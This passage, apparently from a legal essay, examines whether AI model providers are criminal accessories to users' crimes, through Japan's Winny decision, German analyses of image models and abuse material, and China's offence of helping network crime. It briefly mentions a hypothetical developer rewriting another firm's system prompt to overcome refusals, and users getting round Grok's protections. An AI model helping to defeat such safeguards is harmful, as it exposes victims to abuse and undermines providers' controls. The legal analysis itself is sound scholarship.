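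The justices did not think the evidence proved that Kaneko had the necessary intent, however. He had announced his progress on an internet thread where many comments came from people who probably wanted Winny for infringement. He had read magazine articles saying that Winny users were safe from arrest, and he had downloaded many files himself, presumably copyrighted ones. The justices concluded that he knew some people would misuse the new versions and that their number was growing, but they did not find it proven that he knew, and accepted, that misuse had spread beyond an exceptional few.

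The majority answered each point. Opponents of illegal use also wrote on the thread, and Kaneko had asked his testers there to respect the law. The magazine stories were not reliable evidence of what users did, and his own downloads gave him only a superficial impression of the network. His main interest was technical, and Winny 2 made it easy to identify the internet address of anyone who opened a thread on its bulletin board, which would be odd in a program designed only to hide people. The new business model he had written about was one that would properly protect authors. He had also always warned users against infringement. The warnings had not prevented misuse, but they helped persuade the majority that he had not accepted misuse on this scale.

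I find this part of the decision generous. Somebody who has downloaded many files from a network has a sample of what is on it, even if he has never seen a survey. The majority also left open a question about conditional intent. A provider might think that the share of misuse could be five per cent or fifty, not care which, and publish anyway. On ordinary principles that is enough for conditional intent, but Kaneko's acquittal suggests that the judges wanted a firmer belief. Itayama (2026) writes in *再論 Winny事件*, an article in a student law journal at Kyushu University, that Kaneko seems to have had the general kind of intent that Japanese courts normally accept, and that the decision can be read as demanding more.

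### Justice Otani's dissent

Justice Takehiko Otani largely agreed with the majority's test but would have convicted Kaneko under it. He accepted that Kaneko mainly aimed to develop useful technology and did not want to spread illegal copies, but an accessory does not need such a wish. Kaneko knew how easily people could infringe with Winny and that he was offering it to everybody without limit. Otani thought Kaneko must have learned from the thread, the magazines and the downloads that misuse was common, even if he didn't know the percentage. By continuing to publish Winny without any measure to curb misuse, he had accepted it. Otani also took the warnings as a sign that Kaneko had seen the danger.

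Otani also used the surveys to estimate how many Winny users were breaking the law. In one sample of 1.2 million file entries, some 40 per cent were straight copies of commercial music, films and similar works. In another, of about 20,000 entries, about half were video, music and games, and people had presumably shared 90 per cent of those without permission. Otani put the number of internet users in Japan at slightly more than 30 million. Some three per cent of them used file-sharing software, and about a third of those used Winny most, which makes roughly 300,000 people. If the share of infringing files is also the share of infringing users, about 120,000 of them were breaking the law. Otani conceded that the numbers for 2003 should be somewhat lower, because one survey dated from 2006.

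Otani then rejected the argument that the usefulness of Kaneko's act might justify it. The test already allowed for usefulness by requiring a high probability of misuse, and he did not want to count it twice. He was more sympathetic about the sentence. Kaneko had sought no profit and had closed the website quickly when investigators advised him to. Otani also thought the police had acted too hastily, before any rightholder had complained to Kaneko and before the authorities had issued any general warning to providers of such software. He suspected that concern about innovation lay behind the majority's conclusion. That concern had already shaped their test, so in his view the developer received the benefit of it twice.

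### Why count the other users?

Toyota (2012) sets out a theoretical difficulty with the second route in *幇助犯における「線引き」の問題について*, an article on where to draw the line for accessories. Criminal lawyers normally link an accessory to one principal and one crime. If a particular user is determined to infringe, Winny helps him just as much whether or not the other users are honest, so the danger to the owner of the 25 video games doesn't depend on how many people use the software lawfully. On this reasoning, Kaneko should be liable for each determined infringer, and the 40 per cent figure is irrelevant.

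Toyota still defends the court. A provider is plainly not an accessory if every user of the tool is honest, and plainly is one if every user is a criminal and the provider knows it. Someone who supplies thousands of strangers at once will usually fall between these extremes, and the judge can only decide whether he is an accessory by looking at the users as a whole. Toyota calls a provider who counts as an accessory the "centre of danger". The idea comes from civil copyright law, where an author who cannot sue thousands of infringers may want an injunction against the business whose system they all use. Toyota finds a criminal parallel in the offence of distributing obscene material, which covers the distributor, who supplies many people, but not the individual customer.

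The court did not explain what "exceptional" means. Yano, a judge who assisted the Supreme Court and wrote a commentary on the case, denies that it means a fixed percentage. Toyota quotes him as saying that judges should ask case by case whether the situation has become one society cannot ignore. Shimada would ask whether one can still blame only the unlawful users. Other commentators think it is enough that the offenders are not very few. Toyota prefers a more lenient reading, on which a provider is liable only if there are enough likely offenders around him to make him the centre of danger. He accepts, however, that Winny's 40 per cent was enough.

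Itayama objects instead that excusing the provider because a small share of misuse is negligible beside the benefit to everybody else sacrifices some victims to the general good, which Itayama considers too close to utilitarianism. Following the criminal law scholar Osamu Magata, Itayama argues that the share matters because society does not see supplying something as a dangerous act if hardly anybody abuses it, even if the provider knows for certain that a few people will. This approach may be little better for the copyright owners whose works those few distribute.

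Hayashi, another critic, thought the court should have weighed Winny's usefulness directly and found that Kaneko had not helped a crime at all. Kamei (2014), in *Winny 事件最高裁決定と「中立的行為」論*, replies that kitchen knives are extremely useful too. If usefulness alone ruled out help, a shopkeeper could sell a knife to someone he knew was planning a murder and not count as helping. The reply is convincing for a sale to one known customer but less so for a sale to the public, where a court could consider usefulness without protecting the shopkeeper who knows about the murder.

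### From gamecocks to a shared home

Japanese scholars began to study neutral acts seriously about thirty years ago, under German influence, but Japanese judges had been deciding such cases for much longer without using the term. In 1932 the highest court convicted a poultry dealer who had sold gamecocks to the organisers of illegal gambling, knowing how the birds would be used. In 1990 the Tokyo High Court convicted printers who had produced a booklet advertising an illegal prostitution business. The police had previously warned them about such work, and they took the order on condition that it would not appear in their accounts. Like the German bank employee who disguised his customers' transfers, they had adapted an ordinary service to suit a crime.

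In 1994, by contrast, the Kumamoto District Court acquitted a buyer of diesel who had realised that it was cheap because the sellers were evading fuel tax. The court reasoned that he had only pursued his own interests as a customer. In *中立的幇助に関する覚書*, Adachi (2025), a criminal lawyer at Ritsumeikan University, treats the case as proof that intent alone cannot solve the problem, because the buyer knew of the crime and his purchases were indispensable to it. Adachi argues that the buyer's position as an ordinary party to a sale protected him. The article grew out of an opinion that Adachi wrote for the defence in a tax case, which helps explain why it favours helpers, but its reading of the diesel judgment is fair.

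Two decisions since Winny point the same way:

- In 2015 the Tokyo High Court acquitted a man who ran a mail-receiving service. Fraudsters had used his address for money that they were trying to trick victims into sending. The judges thought it unreasonable to infer that he had accepted this use of his service. Adachi concludes that the operator of such a business must know of specific circumstances that point to the crime.
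- In 2019 the same court acquitted the partner of a foreign man who had stayed in Japan after his permission expired. A lower court had held that sharing a home and an income made the illegal stay easier. The High Court replied that the couple had simply continued the life they had led before the permission ran out. They ran a restaurant together openly, and the partner had neither hidden the man nor deceived the authorities.

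The mail service operator is a useful comparison for the host of an AI model, since he dealt with each customer and still went free because he did not know enough. The partner's case is further from AI, but it indicates that judges may give weight to a helper's ordinary conduct even when the helper knows of the offence.

Scholars disagree about whether Winny belongs in this line of cases. Kamei thinks it does not. The justices avoided the vague concept of a neutral act, and the case was special because Kaneko supplied an unlimited number of strangers. On this reading, the second route applies to any tool offered to the public, even one with no lawful use, though a prosecutor could then easily show that most users are criminals. Adachi replies that the court required specific circumstances of misuse only because Winny also had lawful uses. Handing someone a pistol on request looks like help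 with violence in itself, but handing over a kitchen knife looks that way only in the middle of a fight.

They also disagree about the defence that somebody else would have supplied the tool. Itayama recounts that Shimada once proposed counting help only if it made the crime more likely than it would otherwise have been. A hardware seller might then go free if an unsuspecting shop next door would have sold the same screwdriver. A publisher of open-weight models could rely heavily on this argument, because similar models are usually available to download. Itayama rejects it as speculation about hypothetical events, and Adachi also considers only what actually happened. Otani noted that another file-sharing program, WinMX, was more popular than Winny, but he treated this as at most a reason to regard the offence as minor.

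### A hundred million users and a thousand

Adachi and Itayama do not discuss AI models, and Toyota wrote ten years before ChatGPT appeared. But Toyota would apply the second route beyond newly developed software, to any tool that can be used for good or ill and that people supply in bulk to the public. AI models fit that description. The court's test was about copyright infringement, but neither Toyota's nor Kamei's reasoning depends on the type of crime.

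Suppose a general chatbot has 100 million users, 0.1 per cent of whom use it to commit crimes, and a niche tool has 1,000 users, 40 per cent of whom do so. Winny can be compared with both, using rough figures derived from Otani's surveys.

| | Users | Share who offend | Offenders | Honest users for each offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 100,000,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 999 |
| Niche tool | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 1.5 |
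| Winny, 2003 (rough estimate) | 300,000 | 40% | 120,000 | 1.5 |

If judges go by proportion, the chatbot's provider is not liable under the second route, because one user in a thousand is an exception in any ordinary sense of the word. The niche tool's provider meets the objective part of the test and can be convicted if the prosecution proves intent. Yet the chatbot helps 250 times as many offenders as the niche tool, and nearly as many as Winny did.

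The best argument for this result is in the last column. Withdrawing the chatbot would take it away from 999 honest people for each offender stopped, while withdrawing the niche tool would take it away from one or two. Going by absolute numbers would also penalize a provider for growing. If the chatbot's users increased tenfold, so would the offenders, although the provider had done nothing differently, and a firm could keep below a fixed number of offenders only by staying small.

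Still, the proportion of offenders is easy to manipulate. If the niche tool's owner sells it to the chatbot's provider, who adds it as a menu item, its 400 offenders become a tiny share of 100 million users. A sensible court would then assess the menu item separately, as the Karlsruhe court in effect did with the weapons section of a darknet forum. The Winny judges did not have to choose which group of users to count, because the program had only one network.

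They did pass over a similar problem. The 40 per cent referred to files, while their test refers to people, and a few enthusiasts may have been sharing most of the illegal files. Otani at least admitted that he was using the share of files in place of the share of people. For a chatbot, the two shares could be far apart. If honest users each send ten requests a day and the 100,000 offenders, using automated scripts, each send a thousand, the offenders account for about nine per cent of all requests. A prosecutor would cite that figure, while the defence would point out that the offenders are only 0.1 per cent of users.

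The number of infringers may also matter more than the word "exceptional" suggests. Otani wrote that as more ill-intentioned people receive the software, the danger grows in quantity as well as in probability. Yano's question, whether society can still ignore the situation, is compatible with this view. Toyota's centre of danger is too, since an author's wish to stop everybody at once becomes stronger as infringers multiply. None of the three was considering a product with 100 million users.

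It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on the seriousness of the crime. The official translation refers to use that "cannot be tolerated as exceptional", which seems to leave judges room to tolerate less when lives are at stake. The Japanese phrase is more neutral, roughly "a range of people who cannot be called exceptional". Read strictly, it would set the same threshold for copied films as for murder. I doubt that a Japanese court would apply that threshold if one in a thousand users of a product were planning a killing, but the decision offers no other.

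### A provider with logs

The lack of figures helped Kaneko. If the courts could not establish how people were using Winny in September 2003, they could hardly find that he knew it from rumours, magazine articles and his own downloads.

Unlike Kaneko, the host of an AI model can use its records to estimate the share of misuse week by week. It could not rely on the Osaka judges' main argument, that a software maker cannot learn who is using the program and for what. Nor could its managers dismiss an internal report as the Supreme Court dismissed the magazines. If the report showed 40 per cent misuse and they left the service unchanged, the prosecution would have the evidence that it lacked against Kaneko.

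The same logs protect a provider whose users are mostly honest. If reliable figures put misuse at 0.1 per cent, the host of the general chatbot need not argue about what it knew, because the objective part of the second route is not met. Logs mainly endanger providers with a high share of misuse and those in the middle, at ten or fifteen per cent, where no court has said whether the objective part is met.

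Here too, a provider may be safer if it monitors use less, because the majority imposed no duty to measure misuse. Otani's approach would reduce that advantage, because he was willing to infer knowledge from the program's features and the way its author distributed it. The majority's reasoning does not prevent a judge from inferring knowledge when a host has switched off its own statistics, but Kaneko's case is not a precedent for doing so, because he never had any statistics.

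The charge against Kaneko covered only the versions he released in September 2003, more than a year after he began publishing Winny. The justices examined what he knew at that time. AI developers also release improved models every few months, and each release is a new act, done with whatever the developer has learned since the last one.

Developer A, which published a general image model with filters, should be safe in Japan. Like Kaneko, it cannot see what strangers do at home, but unlike him, it probably has only a small share of offenders among its users. The second route helps A more than the German test, which may not count the download's lawful value to other people. As in Germany, A would be at risk if it published a second version after learning about misuse, and in Japan the offenders would only have to be more than an exceptional few.

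Developer B hosts the chatbot that answered a future gunman's questions. The prosecution cannot use the second route, however much B records, because only one user among millions is dangerous. It can use the first route only if somebody at B knows of a specific crime that the user is about to commit, and only for help that B gives after learning of it.

Developer C rewrote the system prompt of another firm's model so that C's app would produce banned content. If ordering that content is a crime, the second route fits C well, because C can see the orders and its change to the prompt attracts the customers who place them. A court would not have to ask whether C was a careless researcher who had overlooked the harmful uses of a useful invention, which is how Otani saw Kaneko.

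Developer D knew that the buyers of its scam model were fraudsters, so the prosecution does not have to prove what share of users would commit crimes with it. D is in the same position as the poultry dealer of 1932, except that the scam model, unlike a gamecock, has no other use.

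## Safeguards and warnings as evidence of intent

Kaneko's warnings to Winny users helped persuade Japan's Supreme Court that he had not accepted widespread infringement. In Germany, a similar warning could help convict an AI provider, according to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' January 2026 study of image models used to make child sexual abuse material. The researchers conclude that a clause forbidding this use does not protect the provider and may even serve as proof of intent. They give far more credit to technical safeguards.

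### The Passau study

The computer scientists in the team wrote a template scenario with a user who deliberately requests illegal images, a model that produces them, and a person legally responsible for the model, such as a researcher, an independent developer or a company's representative. In the baseline, the provider has published a general-purpose model for download. The provider took state-of-the-art measures against abuse images during training, but its terms of use do not ban them, and it has no contact with the model after release. The team then varied eleven properties, including the model's purpose, the terms of use, the quality of moderation, the form of release, and functions for storing, sharing or selling users' images.

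Two prosecutors and two legal scholars separately assessed who would be liable in each version. The computer scientists compared the two sets of answers, and the whole group discussed the differences until the lawyers agreed. The article reports only the agreed results, but the study's website, by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, also lists the separate answers. Agreement among four specialists is useful evidence of how German lawyers might argue, but weaker evidence of what a court would decide, particularly since their first answers differed.

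The lawyers interpreted statutes and did not analyse the case law on accessories. The only court decisions they cite concern CompuServe, an early internet provider. In 1998 a Munich judge gave the head of its German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers could reach abuse images through the service. A higher court overturned the conviction in 1999. The lawyers knew of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI when they wrote the article.

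Section 27 of the Criminal Code covers anyone who intentionally helps, so the researchers oversimplify when they write that the company's legal representative may be liable but not its employees, such as developers. They come closer to the general rule later in the article, where they warn that any contributor whose actions enabled the misuse may face liability.

### Filters, and the day they have to work

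The researchers think a provider is unlikely to be convicted of aiding a user's crime if its safeguards match the state of the art and reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates. If the safeguards are missing or outdated, a court may infer that the provider consciously accepted the risk. The researchers recommend removing illegal images from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, testing it with simulated attacks before release (red-teaming), and monitoring its use afterwards.

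They do not say how many illegal requests a filter has to stop. Steffen Herbold, who led the team, applied the standard to a real product in January 2026, when users of the platform X were turning photographs of people, some of them minors, into revealing images with its chatbot Grok. X responded by limiting access to paying users. Haimerl's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* (2026) reports that Herbold doubted this was enough, given how easily people could get round Grok's protections. A month later, Verfassungsblog's *KI ohne Verantwortung?* (2026) described the affair as a test of how far criminal law reaches the operators of private infrastructure.

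The researchers also say that the safeguards must be up to date when the user gains access to the model. For a hosted model, this happens with every request. For an open-weight model, it happens at download, not publication. If Developer A published its image model in 2026 and the stranger downloaded it in 2029, A's filters would have to meet the 2029 standard.

This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary rule that an accessory must have intent when he gives the help. A's act was the upload, and if the filters were good that day, their ageing does not show that he accepted the risk of misuse. A prosecutor would need to point to a later act, such as releasing a new version, or to a duty to take the old files down. The researchers' view is more persuasive if A still controls the download page, learns that users have defeated the filters and leaves the page unchanged. Some scientific archives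 do not let authors change or delete their deposits, so the researchers recommend archives with a removal procedure.

### A ban in the terms of use

Terms of use are a contract, and a user who breaks them faces only civil consequences, so they cannot excuse the provider from criminal liability. The researchers add that an explicit ban in the terms can serve as evidence that the provider "foresaw—and accepted!—the risk". Svenja Wölfel, one of the legal scholars, was slightly more cautious in Haimerl's press release, saying that the ban may show awareness of the risk and thus indicate intent.

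A clause banning abuse images is good evidence of foresight, and it would undermine a provider's claim that the possibility had never occurred to him. It does not show the acceptance that conditional intent also requires, because people ban things they seriously want to prevent as well as things they are prepared to put up with. A filter proves foresight equally well, since a provider would not build one against images he thought impossible, yet the researchers count a good filter in his favour. The difference must be that a filter stops images, while a clause on its own stops hardly any. That is a reason to give the clause little weight, but not to count it against the provider.

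Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 conscientious providers include a ban on criminal use in their terms, and so do 95 of every 100 indifferent ones, because their lawyers copy the same standard text. The clause then doesn't help a judge decide which kind of provider is on trial. If only 60 of every 100 indifferent providers include it, the clause slightly favours the defence. It could be evidence that a provider accepted its users' crimes only if indifferent providers used it more often than conscientious ones, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

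The Winny judges also disagreed about what warnings prove, but none of them looked at the warnings alone, and a German court would also consider the provider's other conduct. If a provider closes the accounts of users who break the ban on criminal use in its terms, that shows it meant the ban seriously. If it receives complaints for months and never enforces the ban, its inaction is much stronger evidence for the prosecution than the clause itself.

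If courts counted the clause against providers, lawyers would advise leaving it out, and honest users would lose a plain statement of the rules. By contrast, the European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, list "usage restrictions" among the safeguards that a provider of image systems could adopt. The phrase may refer to technical limits instead of contract terms, but it would be odd to recommend a safeguard and then treat it as evidence of intent.

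### Expecting misuse and accepting it

The researchers raise the same problem with technical expertise. A provider might say he trusted that nobody would make abuse images with his model. The researchers reply that, given how people typically use generative AI, one could argue that an experienced person does not fully trust this and therefore acts with intent.

The first half of the reply is right, but its conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose 200,000 people download an image model and one in 10,000 of them, or 20 people, tries to make abuse images. Excellent filters stop 15, and five succeed. A competent developer can expect this outcome before releasing the model. If only trust that nobody will succeed excludes intent, this developer acts with intent despite the filters, although the researchers themselves consider a conviction unlikely in such a case. Their conclusion about filters makes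 sense only if a provider may expect some misuse without being treated as having accepted it.

In 2023 the BGH decided a case that supports this distinction. The accused had run a data centre in a former military bunker and rented out servers, some of which customers used for criminal trade. Safferling (2023), in *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz im Cyberbunker Fall*, sets out why they were not accessories to their customers' crimes. An accessory's intent must extend to the essential features of the crime, especially what makes it wrong and whom or what it attacks. It is not enough that he is willing to further some offence or other. The bunker's operators did not know who had rented the servers in question or what the tenants did with them. They only thought it generally possible that the servers served crime, and put up with that. (They did not go free, because the courts convicted them of the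 separate offence of belonging to a criminal organisation.)

If this was not enough in the bunker operators' case, a developer's general awareness that people misuse AI cannot be enough either. But the case gives a conscientious developer only limited protection. Someone who has written a ban on child abuse images, or a filter against them, has thought about one particular crime, with its own victims and its own kind of wrong. The more exact a risk assessment is, the more likely it is to meet the requirement that the prosecutors could not meet in the bunker case. The developer then has to rely on not having accepted the crime, or on the BGH's rules for neutral acts.

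The main gap in the Passau researchers' analysis is that they do not discuss those rules. For a helper who merely suspects a crime, the BGH's test seems to depend on the probability that the individual user is an offender, which in the example above is 0.01 per cent with or without filters. Publishing a general image model with outdated safeguards, or none, would then not by itself make the provider an accessory. The researchers' warning therefore seems too severe for general models. They may mean to set a similar limit when they refer to a risk that criminal law still tolerates, but they do not say where that limit lies.

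A prosecutor could reply that the test is untried on downloadable software. The prosecutor could also argue that once most other models have filters, a model without them may attract offenders, raising their share of its users well above one in 10,000.

The gap matters less for models with a suspicious purpose. The researchers mention small add-ons, traded on the darknet, that specialise an image model in abuse material. The makers' intent is obvious there without considering whether a filter is missing. Models that advertise nudity are a less clear case. Adult nudity is generally lawful, so the advertisement proves little on its own, but the researchers think it can help to prove intent where other circumstances suggest misuse. They recommend a thorough risk evaluation and strong countermeasures for such models. A provider cannot rely on limiting the model to drawings or cartoons either.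 In Germany, a user who makes such images without meaning to spread them commits no offence, but the provider usually cannot tell what a user means to do.

### Whoever changed the model last

If another developer has modified the model, the researchers think liability shifts primarily to whoever modified it last, because the original maker is further removed from the user. This favors Developer A if the stranger got the model from someone who had already removed the filters, but it counts against Developer D, who trained an existing model on successful scams.

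A strict rule holding the last person to modify a model responsible would produce strange results. Suppose one programmer removes the filters, a second compresses the model to run on a laptop, and a user makes abuse images with the compressed version. The second programmer modified the model last, but the first made the crime easier in the way that matters, by removing the filters. A German court would look at each person's own act and intent, as the BGH did in the construction case. The researchers also call for assessing each party's contribution, so "last" is best read as a rule of thumb for identifying whoever weakened the safeguards.

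Developer C rewrote only the system prompt and did not touch the model's files. By the same reasoning, that hardly helps C, because C still overcame the model's refusals. A safeguard that one business installs can thus become evidence against a later business that gets around it, because the later business cannot easily claim that it overlooked a refusal it had to overcome.

### Hosted models and open release

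The researchers advise providers to host their models rather than offer them for download, because a host can update its filters, remove illegal images and, as a last resort, shut down the service. This is sensible advice for preventing abuse, but it may reduce a provider's legal risk less than the researchers suggest. They concede that hosting may make a provider more aware of misuse and trigger legal duties, for example over illegal material it stores. If a host learns of abuse images and rejects countermeasures because of the cost, a prosecutor could use that decision against it.

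For many researchers, a hosted model is not a realistic alternative. A university group can put a file online once, but it can seldom pay for servers and moderators for years after its grant ends. If it took the advice literally, it would publish nothing, and other scientists could not examine the model or repeat the experiments. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that current law may unintentionally criminalise researchers who share open-weight models, and that it may force start-ups that only adapt existing models to pay for extensive moderation. They ask legislators to clarify which low-risk uses need less moderation.

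Foreign developers cannot avoid German criminal law by keeping their servers abroad, because it covers crimes that users commit in Germany wherever the server is. For child abuse images, it can apply even when everything happens abroad and no German is involved. An American student who releases an image model therefore has some reason to worry about prosecution in Germany, even if the American purpose test would protect her at home.

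*Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper by the digital-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch on the planned EU amendments, proposed that providers should not answer for third parties who misuse their systems or break the safeguards. This protection would apply only to providers who take appropriate precautions and whose systems do not explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. The EU adopted part of this idea. Its legislators require providers to consider foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards, but only those that need no "significant technical modification". They also take account of open-source release when deciding what corrections a provider must make.

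If Developer A's filter is separate software that a user can switch off by deleting a line of code, switching it off is hardly a significant modification. A has a much better argument that the modification was significant if it trained the refusals into the model itself and the stranger had to retrain the model to remove them.

### The AI Act and the incentive not to look

The Passau researchers argue that compliance with the AI Act can also be relevant to intent. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and monitor their products after sale, and providers of the largest general-purpose models have similar duties. A provider that performs these duties properly should notice that an image model can produce abuse images. But these rules do not cover every image model, and the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

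The same amendments introduced a more direct rule, which applies from 2 December 2026 according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans the sale or release of AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards and for which such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The legislators describe safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. This is close to the Passau standard, except that an authority applying the ban doesn't have to show that the provider wanted or accepted any crime.

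A breach of the ban is therefore weak proof of complicity, because a provider who tested its filters badly breaches it just as an indifferent one does. Compliance is stronger evidence, and it favours the defence. The legislators state that the ban does not prevent prosecution under criminal law, so a compliant provider has no formal immunity. But a German judge would find it hard to say that a provider who had installed safeguards the EU considers adequate had accepted the remaining misuse. The law also now requires every provider of such systems to foresee abuse, since none can judge whether its safeguards are adequate without doing so, and a court could hardly treat that foresight as the guilty mind.

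If courts treated safeguards and warnings as evidence of intent, they would punish careful developers. Two firms might release similar image models, but only the first commissions a risk assessment, which estimates how many users will try to make abuse images and finds that the filters miss a quarter of the attempts. If the first firm's managers were tried, the report would be the main exhibit, while the second firm's managers would say that they had no idea. Expertise reduces this difference between the firms, because a judge can infer that any experienced developer foresaw some misuse, with or without a report. But then both firms foresaw misuse, and foresight can't explain why a court should convict either firm's managers.

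It is better to look at what each firm did next. If the first firm improved its filters after reading the report, the report is evidence for the defence, because it documents why the firm took that precaution. The second firm has no such evidence. Its managers' silence does not prove that they accepted misuse either, but a judge may find conditional intent without any report if there is evidence that they thought misuse possible and did not care how common it was.

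Legislators could also bar prosecutors from using a risk assessment to prove intent if the provider acted on it. American courts follow a comparable rule in civil cases, where a plaintiff may not use the defendant's repairs after an accident to prove fault. Such a bar would be unusual in Germany, where criminal judges weigh evidence freely. It should not protect a firm that reads a report of widespread abuse and does nothing, since a court is unlikely to see clearer evidence that the firm accepted the abuse.

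The most direct way to test whether a model will produce abuse images is to prompt it for them, but a tester who succeeds may have committed the crime the test was meant to prevent. The EU's ban allows red-teaming only where national law provides a defence. Developers therefore need legal advice before they test their filters thoroughly, and some will choose not to test.

Even if courts took the sensible view of foresight, testing for weaknesses would still put a firm at a disadvantage. A firm that finds a serious weakness it cannot afford to fix must cancel the release or risk a conviction, while a competitor that never tested can claim it trusted its filters. The EU's new ban reduces the competitor's advantage for image systems, because a provider cannot show that its safeguards work without testing them. But the ban covers only sexual images, so a small developer whose text model could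 write scam messages still has little legal reason to find out how often it does.

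## Offences that punish help in its own right

Prosecutors often cannot use the ordinary rules on accessories against people who help online crime. The fraudster may work under a false name from a compound in Myanmar, so that no court can establish what he did. One supplier may serve thousands of swindlers who each take too little to commit a crime. Or the buyer may lose interest, or the police may arrest him, before he commits the crime. Legislators have responded with separate offences that punish supplying help or a tool without making the supplier an accessory to anyone else's crime.

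Some of these offences cover only tools built for crime, while others cover any help, however ordinary, and depend on what the supplier knew or believed. The first type poses little risk to the developer of a general AI model. The second poses more, because every such developer knows something about misuse. China has the most experience with the second type.

### China's offence of helping network crime

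Article 287-2 of China's Criminal Law, in force since November 2015, applies to anyone who clearly knows that others are using an information network to commit crimes and helps them in serious circumstances. The help can be technical support, such as internet access, server hosting or online storage, or a business service, such as advertising or payment processing. Both lists are open-ended, so access to an AI model would probably count. The maximum sentence is three years, and a company can commit the offence. Developer D's firm could therefore be fined for selling its scam model, although no Chinese court could convict it of ordinary fraud.

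Yu Gaizhi and Chen Bowen's *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪的适用困境及其克服* (2025), an article on the difficulties of applying the offence, explains why legislators created it. Online crime has split into specialised jobs, and the people who do them often have no clear agreement with one another, which makes a joint crime hard to prove. Some helpers also do more harm, and earn more, than the people who commit the fraud. The new offence let prosecutors charge helpers without relying on complicity, so they had less to prove.

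In 2019 China's highest court and highest prosecution office issued an interpretation that defines "serious circumstances" mostly by fixed thresholds. Helping three or more recipients is enough, as is processing payments of 200,000 yuan or earning 10,000 yuan from the help. The Winny judges in Japan asked what proportion of users were offenders, which a Chinese judge applying these thresholds does not need to do. Any popular AI model passes the three-recipient threshold, so its provider's defence has to rest almost entirely on what the provider knew.

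Prosecutors normally still have to verify that the people who received the help committed crimes. Where circumstances make this impossible, the interpretation allows the helper to be held liable if the amounts reach five times the usual threshold or the consequences are especially grave. Suppose that 500 swindlers, whom the police never identify, each move 2,000 yuan through the same payment service. Fraud normally becomes a crime in China at 3,000 yuan, so perhaps none of them has committed one. But together they have moved a million yuan, five times the usual threshold for the helping offence, so a court could convict the operator even if none of the 500 committed a crime.

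### How judges infer knowledge

Under Article 11 of the 2019 interpretation, judges may find that a supplier knew of the crime, unless there is evidence to the contrary, if the supplier:

- carried on after a warning from a regulator;
- received a report of misuse and did not perform a legal duty to deal with it;
- charged a clearly abnormal price or did business in a clearly abnormal way;
- supplied programs, tools or other support made specially for crime;
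- often used hidden connections, encrypted messages, false identities or the destruction of data to avoid supervision or investigation;
- helped others to avoid supervision or investigation;
- acted in other circumstances that are sufficient to show knowledge.

Fleming's list in *Lauria*, the Californian case on the answering service, is similar. Both lists include an abnormal price and a tool with no lawful use, but an American jury uses such facts to infer purpose.

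*帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪"主观明知"认定规则检视* (Xie Tiantian, 2026) traces how the authorities loosened the knowledge requirement. In an early case about pirated online games, the prosecutors showed that a technician knew he was running unauthorised game servers and that this was illegal. In October 2019, the highest court published model cases in which it was enough that the defendants knew a bank card or a payment service *might* be used for crime. Guidance from 2021 treated trading in five bank accounts, or in 20 of other people's phone cards, as serious circumstances.

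Trial judges went further. One defendant, Xiong, sold a bank card and a phone card for 500 yuan. About 15.5 million yuan passed through the account, some 500,000 of it from fraud. The court noted that the bank had warned Xiong in writing not to sell the account, and imposed 14 months in prison. A customer who receives such a warning knows of a general danger but not what a particular buyer is planning. Another defendant, Chen, lent a card to a cousin's husband for free. According to Xie, the court avoided the question of knowledge and convicted Chen because seven fraud victims had paid money into the account. On that reasoning, an AI provider would be guilty simply because its model had written the scam messages.

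Xie searched 18,504 judgments from 2015 to July 2023 and found 146 in which the judges dealt with a real dispute about knowledge. Xie concludes that the judges stretched the grounds in Article 11 in 98 of these, for example by relying on a signed bank notice or on anti-fraud videos that the defendant had seen. According to Xie, they inferred knowledge backwards from the stolen money in 34 others and weakened the requirement of what the defendant had to know in the remaining 14. Xie therefore classifies all 146 as some form of overreach, which suggests that the categories reflect Xie's criticism as much as the judgments. The study also omits cases in which nobody disputed knowledge. It is good evidence of how judges reason when knowledge is disputed, but not of how many defendants were innocent.

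Xie blames the courts' mistakes partly on a confusion between presumption and inference. If Article 11 contained true presumptions, a judge would have to find knowledge once the prosecutor had proved one of the listed facts, unless the defendant disproved it. But the article only permits the finding, so Xie treats the listed facts as indications of knowledge and thinks a defendant need only raise a reasonable doubt. Chen Liwen (2025), in *论帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪中的"明知"*, accepts presumed knowledge as a practical necessity but wants limits on when and how judges use it.

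In one of Xie's examples, Cai had long provided a fraud group with software and technical tests. Investigators combined his advertisements for tools used in crime, his Telegram messages with the group and its frequent payments to him in USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. None of these would have been enough alone, since many honest programmers use Telegram and accept cryptocurrency. A prosecutor could build a case against Developer D in the same way. There would be no comparable evidence against Developer A, which published a general image model free of charge.

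### A mass offence and the guidance of 2025

For four years prosecutors hardly used Article 287-2. Xie counts the published judgments in a commercial database:

| Year | Judgments | Year | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 | 2020 | 3,402 |
| 2016 | 13 | 2021 | 23,522 |
| 2017 | 46 | 2022 | 12,551 |
| 2018 | 76 | 2023 | 17,110 |
| 2019 | 194 | 2024 | 13,069 |

The increase began with a national campaign against the trade in bank and phone cards, which the government launched on 10 October 2020. Courts issued 2,661 of that year's judgments in its last three months. The figures understate the number of defendants, because courts do not publish every judgment and have published fewer since 2023. Prosecutors charged about 129,000 people under Article 287-2 in 2021 and 64,000 in the first half of 2022, according to Kim's *China's Supreme People's Procuratorate Prosecuted Over 60,000 for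 Cybercrime Aiding*. The offence had become the third most common charge in China.

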